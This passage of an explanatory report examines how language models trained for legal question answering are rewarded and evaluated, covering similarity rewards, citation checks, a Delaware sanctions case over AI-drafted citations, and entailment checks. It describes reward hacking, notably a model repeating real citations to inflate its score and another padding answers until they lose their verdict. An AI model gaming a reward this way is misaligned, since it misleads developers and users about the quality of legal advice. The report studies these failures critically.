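The exponential gives the conclusion more weight, but a wrong answer can still get a higher reward than a correct one. If the last term is $e$ raised to the sum of the three ROUGE scores, the answer with "not" keeps 89% of the reward, and the correct answer in different words keeps only 17%.

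#### What the training achieved

Reinforcement learning raised SyLeR's scores. On 500 questions from China's legal qualification exam, ROUGE-L rose from 27.2 without it to 29.6 with it, and BERTScore rose from 69.5 to 70.6. On 500 questions the public had asked online, ROUGE-L rose from 19.0 to 21.1. Removing only the rewards for the two premises from the reinforcement learning lowered ROUGE-L by 2.0 points on the exam and 1.4 points on the public's questions.

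All of these measures are similarity scores, and ROUGE is part of the reward. The gains show that training increased similarity, as intended, but they are weak evidence that the legal advice improved. According to the paper, measures such as ROUGE do not adequately assess legal validity.

Three graduate students of Chinese law also graded answers to 50 of the public's questions on a scale of 1 to 5. SyLeR averaged 4.65 for correctness, compared with 4.41 for the best of three other fine-tuned systems, and its lead in trustworthiness was larger (4.72 against 4.23). This is better evidence that the whole system gives good answers. But we can't tell how much the reward contributed, if anything, because the students did not grade SyLeR without reinforcement learning, and the runner-up also differed in how it searched for law and set out its reasoning. The students could also see the reference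 answer, and the correctness grade depended partly on how closely a response matched it.

### Has anyone isolated the effect of a similarity reward?

Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* They used GRPO to train three related models on questions about Thai corporate and commercial law. They rewarded every version for using the right format, for citing only sections in the search results it received, and for citing the correct sections.

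In one version, the reward for the answer's text was its embedding similarity to the reference. In the other, a language-model judge gave points for covering the reference's content and not contradicting it. GPT-4o then rated the answers to the test questions.

| Model | Reward for the answer's text | Coverage of the reference (0 to 1) | Answers that contradict the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Before training | 0.59 | 16.0% |
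| | Judge | 0.63 | 14.0% |
| | Similarity | 0.72 | 17.7% |
| Typhoon2 | Before training | 0.56 | 14.5% |
| | Judge | 0.71 | 9.7% |
| | Similarity | 0.77 | 12.4% |
| OpenThaiGPT1.5 | Before training | 0.56 | 17.7% |
| | Judge | 0.67 | 13.0% |
| | Similarity | 0.72 | 14.5% |

All three models covered more of the reference when trained with the similarity reward than with the judge's reward, but they also contradicted it more often, as the tests on negation would suggest. Still, two of the three contradicted the reference less often after similarity training than before any of this training, so the reward did not make those two worse overall.

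Akarajaradwong and colleagues also average coverage, consistency with the reference and citation accuracy into one joint score. The similarity reward gets the best joint score for all three models because its gains in coverage outweigh the extra contradictions. It also needs up to 2.5 times less computing. A developer who looked only at the joint score would choose the similarity reward and might not notice that the model contradicts the reference more often than it would with the judge.

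The gap in contradictions is small, between 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points. The judge's reward also had an advantage, because it directly penalized contradictions, which the test counted.

*Shaping Explanations* (2025), which is not specific to law, found that the choice of reward affected how highly a model's explanations were rated more than how often its answers were right. The study compared versions of a model trained with embedding similarity, ROUGE or a language-model judge as the reward. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 0.581, 0.580 and 0.580. But when three other language models compared the outputs in pairs, they rated the version trained on embedding similarity 47 Elo points above the one trained on ROUGE, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons between the two.

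None of these studies had lawyers compare a model trained with a similarity reward to the same model trained identically but without it. The SyLeR experiments include such a pair but score it only by similarity. The Thai figures count contradictions of a reference answer, which are not always legal errors. A similarity reward probably lets legal errors through, given how the scores work, and the Thai contradictions give this some support. But nobody has shown how many invalid answers such a reward causes.

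### When the reward only measures how legal an answer looks

The most dramatic failure comes from a cruder reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to produce text with the outward signs of legal expertise. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3). It did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

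This experiment tests surface features rather than resemblance to a reference answer, so its figures don't apply to ROUGE or BERTScore. It does show what can happen when a reward leaves out correctness altogether.

The test used 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of American legal reasoning tasks. The model had to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

| Measure | Before training | After training |
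|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a usable answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among usable answers | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model mostly stopped giving an answer. When it did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, but this is based on only about 35 responses. On a smaller test set, accuracy among usable answers fell from 54% to 20%, but the model gave only five usable answers after training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's legal reasoning got better or worse.

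Sahoo and Shenk call the behavior strategic abstention, but a simpler explanation is that many responses were cut off before they reached the answer line. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, while the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than fits. By the second half of training the average response was 250 tokens long, so many probably hit the limit. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't separate this from a learned reluctance to answer, and that a test with a higher limit would settle it. They also trained only one model, in a single run.

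A similarity reward could also encourage padding, depending on the formula. ROUGE-1 as defined earlier measures only recall, so extra text never lowers the score and may raise it by matching more words in the reference. Versions that include precision penalize padding.

Sahoo and Shenk propose several fixes that they did not test. They suggest adding a reward for correct answers. They estimate that a bare "Answer: Yes" earned about 2 points less than a typical response late in training, so the reward for correctness would have to exceed 2 points for a short correct answer to compete. They also suggest asking for the answer first, limiting the reward for length, and counting only citations that appear in a database of cases.

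### Rewards for correct results and sound reasoning

Other researchers have put correctness into the reward from the start. This is easiest for multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the chosen option. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions of this kind from Chinese legal exams, using

$$R=0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}}+0.1\,R_{\text{format}}+0.1\,R_{\text{validity}}$$

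Accuracy and format each earn 0 or 1 point. For validity, a language model reads the reasoning and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for agreement with the expected solution. It is instructed to consider the syllogism and the form of citations.

The fine-tuned model averaged 48.0% on three Chinese legal benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 50.4% after. In a separate comparison, adding the validity reward to the other two rewards sped up training and raised accuracy.

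But the reward gives little weight to validity. A model that picks the right option in the right format earns 1.0 of a possible 1.2 points even if its reasoning is worthless. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyze the model's step-by-step reasoning, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that its arguments became more valid.

*JPO*, by Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), also rewards the links between reasoning steps. Their models read the facts of a Chinese criminal case and predict the applicable articles, the charge and the sentence. The reward is weighted 75% on these predictions, 6.25% on including all four reasoning steps, and 18.75% on consistency between the steps.

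The program scores the articles by multiplying precision by recall. If the court applied two articles and the model names one of them plus a wrong one, the score is ½ × ½, or 0.25.

Three checks make up the consistency reward:

- **Facts and articles.** A statistical model trained on past cases estimates how probable the cited articles are, given the facts.
- **Articles and charge.** A table gives 2 points if an article directly governs the charge, 1 if it is indirectly relevant and 0 otherwise.
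- **Charge and sentence.** A formula measures how typical the sentence is for that charge in past cases.

The table below shows results for the smallest Qwen model on 20,396 recent cases. The first three measures compare the model's output with the court's decision.

| Measure (0 to 1) | Before reinforcement learning | JPO without the consistency reward | Full JPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 0.873 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
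| Charge | 0.847 | 0.908 | 0.921 |
| Sentence | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.536 |
| Consistency | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.791 |

Consistency improved the most, but the test computes it with the same formulas as the reward. Kang and colleagues recognize that some of their measures mirror the training, and they put more weight on results that don't depend on their format. Adding the consistency reward also raised the sentence score by 0.055. This gain is more convincing because the correct answer is the sentence the court imposed.

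The checks also had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.72 with three legal experts' ratings of the reasoning in 800 cases. But they measure what is usual, so a model can lose reward for a correct sentence in an unusual case. Kang and colleagues say the checks don't capture why particular facts satisfy a statute. Formal verification, in which a program tests whether a conclusion follows from rules written in a logical language, could provide a stricter reward for applying the statute to the facts.

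### Reward models trained on good and bad legal answers

Most legal advice doesn't come with an option or a charge that a program can check. Researchers can instead train a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to give the better one a higher score.

*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains separate reward models for writing style, legal content and the chain of reasoning, which a similarity score mixes together. In one test, a reward model picked one answer to each question from those written by several language models. The answers picked by the reward model for legal content scored an average of 66.3 across five tasks, compared with 49.6 for the average language model. Those picked by Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, scored 68.0, so training on legal pairs gave no advantage in this test.

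*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether an answer is supported by its sources and whether a model declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. A similarity reward discourages a model from declining, because "The documents do not settle this" shares few words with any reference answer, while a confident guess may share many.

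They started with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with six sets of passages, three containing the passage needed to answer it and three without it. Four language models answered every version, and a language-model judge labeled the 2,400 answers. A fixed rule then determined which of two answers was better:

- If the needed passage was missing, declining was better than answering.
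- If the passage was present, an attempted answer was better than declining. Between two attempts, the one with better support in the passages won. If they were equal on that, correctness decided, and then completeness.

Under this rule, an answer can't make up for an unsupported conclusion by covering more points, whereas in SyLeR's sum, high similarity in the premises can offset a wrong conclusion.

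The training improved the reward models' choices between two answers by up to 25.6 percentage points on the Victorian test, and by 16.2 points on questions about American housing statutes. Franzone and colleagues also found that differences in length distorted the results, and that training on pairs closer in length helped substantially. These figures measure how often the reward model picks the answer that the rule ranks higher, not how a model would behave after long training to score well with that reward model.

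### Retiring a reward when it stops helping

A reward can be useful early in training but harmful later. For example, rewarding the right citation format helps at first but adds little once nearly every answer follows the format. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a schedule called LABPO. They also criticize SyLeR's reward for relying mainly on general similarity measures such as ROUGE.

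LABPO rewards correct results throughout training. It adds six auxiliary rewards one at a time, for features such as format, style, real statutes and support for the conclusion. Every 100 training steps, the program tests the model on separate questions. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, the program switches off the current auxiliary reward, returns the model to its best earlier state and moves on to the next.

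On a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases, a version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.7667 before reinforcement learning. It scored 0.7684 after training with only the rewards for correct results, 0.7671 with all the auxiliary rewards on at once, and 0.7786 with LABPO. LABPO's gain is modest, but it suggests that adding more rewards doesn't help unless developers control when they apply.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing the task better. They trained two models with rewards for correct results and one auxiliary reward, the share of an answer's statute citations that are real, checked against a legal database. One model received the auxiliary reward throughout training, and the other received it on LABPO's schedule.

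| Training | Score for applying the right statutes | Share of citations that are real | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Reward always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| LABPO | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, the share of real citations rose from 54% to 93%, but the model barely improved at applying the right statutes. It had learned to repeat real citations. An answer with two real citations and one invented one scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the model repeats one of the real citations nine more times, the score rises to 11/12, or 0.92, even though the answer still contains the invented citation.

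LABPO limited the repetition but did not fix the flaw in the reward. Counting each distinct provision once would remove the benefit of repeating it, although a model could still pad its answer with real provisions that are irrelevant to the case.

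## How can invented or misapplied law be detected?

A similarity score compares an answer only with a reference answer. A citation check compares it with the law itself, in up to five steps:

| Step | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract every citation from the answer | None by itself | Errors in any citation the program overlooks |
| 2. Look up each citation in an official database | Fabricated citations | Real law cited for the wrong thing |
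| 3. Compare quoted words with the official text | Invented or altered quotations | False paraphrases, and accurate quotations that don't fit the case |
| 4. Confirm that the law was in force on the relevant date and applies in the right place | Repealed, outdated and foreign law | Current local law that doesn't support the claim |
| 5. Test whether the law supports the sentence that cites it | Misapplied provisions | Errors in sentences that cite nothing |

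The first three steps are mostly text matching, which programs do well. The fourth also requires the date and place of the events. The fifth requires a person or language model to read and understand the law.

### Finding the citation and looking it up

Programs usually extract citations with search patterns, such as the word "section" followed by a number. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026) tested this method on 200 Ukrainian court decisions, and all 1,903 citations the program extracted were genuine. But the program found only 791 (86%) of the 920 citations already on file, partly because "sections 1–3" can count as one citation or three. Nobody had marked the citations by hand, so the true share of missed citations is unknown.

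An incomplete database can make real law look invented, as the two copies of the national register showed, but its gaps don't cause the opposite error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 citations that language models had produced, in law and other fields, against five databases. It classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. Academic indexes don't cover American case law, so the study relied on the database CourtListener for those cases. It recorded legal citations with no match there as unverifiable rather than fabricated.

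The lookup also has to cover all the law, not only the citations in a reference answer. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) asks models to find the cases that a real court opinion cited. A model may name a real case that the court didn't cite, so human reviewers checked a sample of the citations that weren't in the opinion to separate real cases from invented or unverifiable ones. A program that compared citations only with the reference would treat both as errors.

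### Was the law in force, and does it apply here?

Checking the date is simple if the database stores every version of a provision. A version that took effect on date $s$ and ended on date $e$ covers events on date $t$ if

$$s\le t<e$$

The tenant wrote to her landlord on 1 November, after parliament had cut the repair period from 60 to 30 days, so the program should choose the version with 30 days. If the database held only the current text, the program would make mistakes about older events. For a heating failure from before the change, it would reject an accurate quotation of the 60-day rule and accept the 30-day rule, which did not yet apply.

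Linna and Linna describe complications that checking these dates doesn't resolve. A new law may apply retroactively, although in criminal cases conduct counts as an offense only if the law defined it as one at the time. A special act may adopt parts of a general act "where applicable", so the reader must work out which parts apply. For case law, the program has to determine whether a decision binds the court that will hear the dispute, which depends on the country and on how its courts relate to each other.

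### The non-hallucinated statute rate

Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, combined the lookup and the comparison of quoted text into one number, the non-hallucinated statute rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. A search pattern or a language model extracts each citation as a name, a number and the content that the answer attributes to the provision.
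2. An embedding model called SimBERT turns this content into a vector, and does the same for every provision in a database of real statutes. The program selects the real provision with the highest similarity.
3. Fixed rules compare the citation with that provision. The name, the number and the content must all be correct.
4. The program divides the number of citations that pass by the number of all extracted citations.

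For $N$ citations, the rate is

$$\text{NHSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(\text{name}_i\ \text{correct}\land\text{number}_i\ \text{correct}\land\text{content}_i\ \text{correct}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Hu, Xiao and colleagues, who used the rate as a reward in LABPO, state the rules more exactly. The name may be an accepted alias, the number must be identical, and the attributed words must appear as a continuous passage in the official text.

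Similarity is useful here because the program uses it only to find the candidate provision, then applies a rule to check the quotation. It even helps that embeddings are insensitive to small changes. If an answer misquotes a provision by writing "may" for "must", its vector hardly changes, so the program still finds the original provision. It then rejects the quotation because one word is different.

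However, the most similar provision is sometimes the wrong one. Hu, Gan and colleagues collected models' answers to 100 difficult legal questions and replaced each cited statute with the most similar real one. Three lawyers judged 74% to 84% of the replacements correct, depending on the model. A developer who used similarity alone to repair citations would therefore often insert the wrong law.

#### An example with five citations

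Suppose an answer about the broken heating quotes five provisions of the tenancy act, which ends at section 60.

| Citation in the answer | Nearest real provision | Number correct? | Content correct? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 14: "The tenant may reduce the rent if the landlord has not repaired a serious defect within 30 days of written notice" | Section 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 16: "The landlord must keep the heating in working order" | Section 12 | No | Yes | No |
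| Section 21: "The landlord may return the deposit within 30 days after the tenant leaves" | Section 21, which has "must" | Yes | No | No |
| Section 92: "The landlord must pay for a hotel while the heating is broken" | Section 12 | No | No | No |
| Section 30: "The tenant may end the lease if a serious defect remains 60 days after written notice" | Section 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The name of the act is correct in all five citations, so the rate is 2/5, or 0.40. But only the first citation helps the tenant. Section 30 is misapplied, because only 44 days have passed since her letter and she can't end the lease yet. The rate still counts it as a success because the section is real and the quotation is accurate.

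The rate also depends on how the answer presents its citations. Hu, Gan and colleagues instruct the extracting model to ignore a citation that gives only a name and number. If the answer mentioned section 92 without describing its content, this fabricated citation would not be counted and the rate would rise to 2/4, or 0.50. An incomplete quotation can also meet the later version's content rule. "The tenant may reduce the rent" passes because it appears word for word in section 14, even though it omits every condition.

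#### What the rate showed

Hu, Gan and colleagues tested 16 systems on 1,988 Chinese legal questions. They also had a language model rate how relevant the cited law was, because a real provision may have little to do with the question. The table shows five of the systems. WisdomInterrogatory is a Chinese model trained for legal work, and GLM4 is a small general-purpose model that the researchers trained to cite statutes.

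| System | Non-hallucinated statute rate | Relevance (0 to 10) | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 6.42 | 0.731 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 6.95 | 0.739 |
| WisdomInterrogatory | 18.1% | 5.44 | 0.721 |
| GLM4 before training | 6.5% | 5.12 | 0.710 |
| GLM4 after training | 38.4% | 7.03 | 0.762 |

The rates are low partly because a model has to reproduce the provision from memory, and even a fair paraphrase counts as a failure. The 0.8% for GPT-4o-mini therefore doesn't mean that it invented 99% of the laws it cited. These models are also well behind the current ones.

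BERTScore gave a rough idea of which systems cited accurately. Across all 16 systems, its rank correlation with the statute rate, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.71. Half of the systems are versions of two small models that the researchers had trained to cite statutes, which probably raised both their BERTScores and their statute rates. But GPT-4o-mini had a higher BERTScore than WisdomInterrogatory, although its statute rate was less than a twentieth as high.

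Three lawyers checked 100 of the answers for hallucinated statute citations, and the automatic measure matched their majority verdict in 98% of cases. That is a good result, but on average only 19% of the 16 systems' citations were not hallucinated. If the sample was similar, a program that labeled every citation as hallucinated would have been right about 81% of the time.

### Does the law support the claim?

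The automatic scores agreed less closely with the lawyers' ratings when the question required more interpretation. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the relevance of the cited law and 0.62 for whether the advice was consistent with the law. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 98%, but they suggest that the last step of a citation check is the hardest.

The scale for the advice was also generous. The researchers told the grading model to give 3 points out of 5 if the reference statute neither supported nor contradicted the advice, then doubled this to 6 out of 10. A model could therefore get a respectable score for advice without any legal support.

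Hu, Xiao and colleagues use a simpler test of support in LABPO. A language model scores the whole response 1 if the cited statutes directly support the conclusion, 0.5 if they might support it, and 0 if they contradict it or are irrelevant. A single score is convenient as a reward, but it doesn't show which citation is wrong. If four provisions support the conclusion and a fifth does not, the grading model may still give the response a 1.

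#### An early detector of gaps in legal analysis

Researchers often call a program that tests whether a source supports a claim a groundedness detector. Hou, Jurayj and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps or Hallucinations?*, built an early one for the texts in CLERC. In that task, a model reads part of an American court opinion and passages from the cases it has to cite, then writes the next paragraph. Hou and colleagues use the neutral word "gap" for a difference between the model's paragraph and the original, and they distinguish three kinds:

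- Intrinsic gaps include repetition, informal style and the wrong citation format.
- Target mismatches are acceptable differences in how the text organizes its citations. For example, the original may list three cases together while the model discusses them one at a time.
- Citation content mismatches include nonexistent cases, missing citations and claims that the cited case doesn't support.

The detector is a language model that receives instructions and up to 20 labeled examples. The researchers labeled 40 texts with a law professor's help, then used half as examples and half for testing. The best F1 score was 67%. The best precision, from a different underlying model, was 80%, so about one in five of the gaps it reported was a false alarm. These figures are imprecise because the test included only 20 texts.

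Hou and colleagues then ran a detector on 500 paragraphs from GPT-4o and 500 from Llama 3 8B. It found an intrinsic gap or a citation content mismatch in 79.5% of the GPT-4o paragraphs and 82.1% of the Llama paragraphs, hence the often-quoted figure that about 80% contained hallucinations. Informal phrases also count toward that figure, so it doesn't measure how many paragraphs contain invalid law. Citation content mismatches alone appeared in about 61% of each model's paragraphs. Even this figure may be too high, because the researchers used the cheaper of their two best detectors, which tended to report too many gaps.

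The acceptable differences are more relevant to similarity scores because each can lower ROUGE even though the legal analysis is acceptable. The detector found target mismatches in 83% of GPT-4o's paragraphs and 85% of Llama's.

#### Newer models still miss wrong pages

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested the final step more directly by altering real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and asking fourteen model configurations to find the errors. Some altered citations named a different case, while others named the right case but the wrong page.

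| Error | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Wrong case | 93% to 100% |
| Wrong page, in legal briefs | 52% to 83% |
| Wrong page, in court opinions | 37% to 61% |

A model can often detect a citation to the wrong case without reading closely, because the wrong case usually concerns a different subject. A citation to the wrong page of the right case is harder to detect. The page has the same parties and much of the same vocabulary, so the model has to determine whether that passage supports the claim. Citing the wrong page is often a minor mistake, since the case may support the claim elsewhere, but a false statement about a real case on the right subject is hard to detect for much the same reason.

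Verma also told the models explicitly to check for support on the cited page. The models then found more errors but raised more false alarms. Suppose a brief has 50 citations, five of them misapplied, and a detector finds 60% of the misapplied ones while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will flag three misapplied citations and four or five good ones. A lawyer who checks only the flagged citations will read seven or eight cases and still miss two errors.

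A language-model judge's 91% agreement with the legal team in the Colombian study suggests that such judges can do better on some material. Verma's task was harder in one respect because it included errors that changed only the page number.

### Leiske v. Kidd: real cases and false claims

A Delaware dispute, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, shows how an error can survive correction. According to a letter of 1 July from the judge, Lori Will (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief in January, and the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' counsel admitted that they had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and had failed to verify the citations.

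Counsel also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries' personal financial interests almost always align with those of the entities they serve. (Fiduciaries are people, such as company directors, who must act in another's interest.) Will notes that this idea doesn't appear in *Perconti*, which is about using corporate funds for personal benefit.

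The corrected citation would pass most of a citation check. *Perconti* exists and comes from the same Delaware court. Without quotation marks, there are no quoted words for the program to compare with the decision. The error can show up only in the last step, which is reading *Perconti* to see whether it supports the claim.

When the defendants objected again, counsel insisted that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* is a real case, but it did not support the arguments. Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them, and asked why the quotation marks were gone but the flawed propositions remained.

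The final opinion came on 13 November. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney*, 2026).

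Opposing lawyers don't always point out such errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight instances in one motion where the cited authorities didn't support the claim, came from the wrong jurisdiction or were misquoted. The court waited for the other side's reply, which flagged one quotation that wasn't in the cited opinion.

### Where citation checks fall short

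#### Missing law

Databases are missing some kinds of decisions more often than others. Will's letter cites *Perconti* by a number from Westlaw, which American lawyers commonly use for decisions that don't appear in printed law reports. A free database may lack such a decision, so someone has to look for it elsewhere and read any match before calling the citation fabricated.

Checking case citations takes time. Liu and colleagues describe it as largely manual work that falls on lawyers, law clerks and judges. They argue that this burden will keep growing even if models make fewer errors. They also built a benchmark for automatic checkers, based on the kinds of errors in real court filings. Looking up a section number is quick, so a court or developer could do that for every citation and reserve careful reading for the claims the result depends on.

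#### Answers that cite nothing

A program that only checks citations can't detect wrong advice that cites no law. If a model wrongly tells the tenant, "You owe no rent for the rest of the lease", and cites nothing, the program will report no errors.

The non-hallucinated statute rate is undefined when the program finds no citation in an answer, because it divides zero by zero. Hu, Xiao and colleagues set the rate to zero in that case. This stops a model from avoiding the check by citing no law, but it also gives zero to a correct answer that leaves out the section number. Excluding answers without a detected citation from the average would let a model raise its average by citing only the laws it knows best.

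The share of answers that a citation check covers can differ greatly between models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, only 5.3% of texts from the base version of the open model OLMo-2 contained a citation, compared with 76% from the version trained to follow instructions. A low number of bad citations from the base version would therefore be almost no evidence about the 94.7% of its texts that have no citation. A developer can make this visible by reporting both the share of legal claims that have a citation and the share of those citations that support the claim.

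## How can one check that the conclusion follows from the law and the facts?

An answer can pass every citation check and still reach the wrong result. Suppose a statute defines theft as taking another person's property with intent to keep it, and A takes B's bicycle, meaning to return it that evening. A model accurately quotes the statute and describes the facts, then concludes that A committed theft. That conclusion doesn't follow, because A never intended to keep the bicycle.

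Logicians call an argument valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A legally invalid answer can therefore contain a logically valid argument if it starts from the wrong rule.

### Three kinds of bad reasoning

Suppose the reference answer is "Theft is taking another person's property with intent to keep it. A took B's bicycle, meaning to return it that evening. A did not commit theft." The table compares three answers with it. A final-answer check tests only whether the result matches the known correct one.

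| Answer | What is wrong | ROUGE-1 | Final-answer check | Citation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the rule and the facts, then says "A committed theft" | The premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow | 0.88 | Fails | Passes |
| Repeats the rule, then says "A took B's bicycle, which was unlocked. A did not commit theft" | The conclusion is correct, but the reasoning is unsound | 0.77 | Passes | Passes |
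| Quotes a neighboring state's statute, which has "use" instead of "keep", repeats the facts, then says "A committed theft" | The argument is valid, but the rule is the wrong one | 0.85 | Fails | Fails only if it tests where the law applies |

ROUGE-1 is highest for the first answer, whose conclusion is the opposite of the correct one, and lowest for the only answer with the correct result.

The second answer passes the other two checks, although the statute doesn't mention locks. If B had locked the bicycle, the same reasoning might have led to the conclusion that A was a thief.

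Checking only the logic would miss the error in the third answer, because A did commit theft under the neighboring state's statute. The final-answer check catches the error only because the two statutes lead to different results here. If A had meant to keep the bicycle, it would be theft under both, and this check would miss the error too. Overlap scores can do better when the wrong rule uses different vocabulary, as in German exam solutions that argue from entirely different provisions, but these two statutes differ by one word.

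### How often do right answers rest on bad reasoning?

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 175 multiple-choice questions about American civil procedure. Each question came with the relevant rules, so the models didn't have to recall them. GPT-4o checked every step of the models' reasoning for misread rules, irrelevant premises and invented facts.

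When GPT-4o itself answered the questions, it chose the right option 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its responses also had error-free reasoning. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the figures were 45.1% and 13.7%. On average, 78% of GPT-4o's steps were free of errors. Mishra and colleagues think this share is high because much of the reasoning restates the question, while most errors occur where the model draws a new inference. SyLeR's reward for the minor premise also encourages restating the question.

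These gaps are probably too large, because the grader wrongly flagged 6% to 14% of the steps that human annotators considered good, depending on the model. GPT-4o's responses had five or six steps on average. If the grader flags each good step independently with a 10% probability, a flawless response of that length has about a 56% chance of having no steps wrongly flagged.

Human annotators also checked 120 responses from four models. Going by the published shares, about 49 responses chose the right option, but about 15 of those, or roughly three in ten, contained at least one flawed step. In *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (2024), two legal experts read the explanations for 16 correct answers from a version of Llama 2, and eight explanations matched the expert analysis. All these models are several generations old, so current models may do much better.

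### Matching each element to a fact

A lawyer would find the error in the bicycle case by splitting the statute into its requirements, or elements, and looking for a fact that meets each one:

| Element | Fact | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking | A took the bicycle | Yes |
| Another person's property | The bicycle belongs to B | Yes |
| Intent to keep it | A meant to return it that evening | No |

The statute requires all three, so A did not commit theft. If nobody knew what A had planned, the last entry would be "not known", and a careful answer would make clear that the result depends on A's plan.

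This check needs a complete list of elements, a record of the facts that doesn't come from the answer, and a person or language model to judge each match. If a model writes its own list, it may leave out the same element it overlooked in its answer.

The list also has to show how the elements combine. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by operators such as "and" and "or". One provision deals with unfair terms that the parties to a consumer contract did not negotiate individually. Kimi K2.5 treated a term as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance and couldn't prove that it had negotiated the term. Two other models correctly treated either condition as enough.

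The difference matters when a gym manager makes up a clause on the spot that limits liability for injuries to €500 and can't prove that the member negotiated it. Under Kimi's version, the clause is not unfair, because nobody drafted it in advance. Kimi's answer contained both conditions, but joining them with "and" produced the wrong result.

### Entailment checks

The entailment check that outperformed the similarity scores in LexFlip only compared two versions of a sentence, but checking whether a legal conclusion follows requires combining a rule with facts.

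Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, give a strict definition. For premises $P$ and a conclusion $H$:

- $P$ entails $H$ if $P\land\neg H$ is impossible, meaning that the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false.
- $P$ contradicts $H$ if $P\land H$ is impossible.
- In all other cases, the relation is neutral.

This definition can be stricter than a lawyer expects. Suppose the theft statute says only that anyone who takes another person's property with intent to keep it commits theft. This doesn't rule out other ways to commit theft, so the conclusion that A is a thief is neutral. It becomes a contradiction if the statute gives a complete definition and if meaning to return the bicycle that evening rules out an intent to keep it. A lawyer would assume both, but someone has to state them for a logic program.

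Such assumptions are common in real contracts. Wang and colleagues used the strict definition to relabel several hundred examples from non-disclosure agreements that other researchers had labeled. In 71 of them, the label changed from entailed to neutral. For example, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. This doesn't strictly entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose.

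They then tested five models in three ways. Each model first classified the examples directly, then translated them into formal logic and classified its own translation. Finally, the researchers ran the translation through Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Always choosing the most common label would give 48% accuracy.

| Model | Direct classification | Model classifies its own translation | Solver classifies the translation |
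|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver comes last for four of the five models, but it makes fewer of the most dangerous errors. When Claude classified the examples directly, it mistook neutral for entailed in 20.3% of them, compared with 3.9% for the solver. The other four models show the same pattern. For some of them, the pattern is partly due to the solver having no usable program to run, since up to 29% of the programs the models wrote still failed after three repair attempts.

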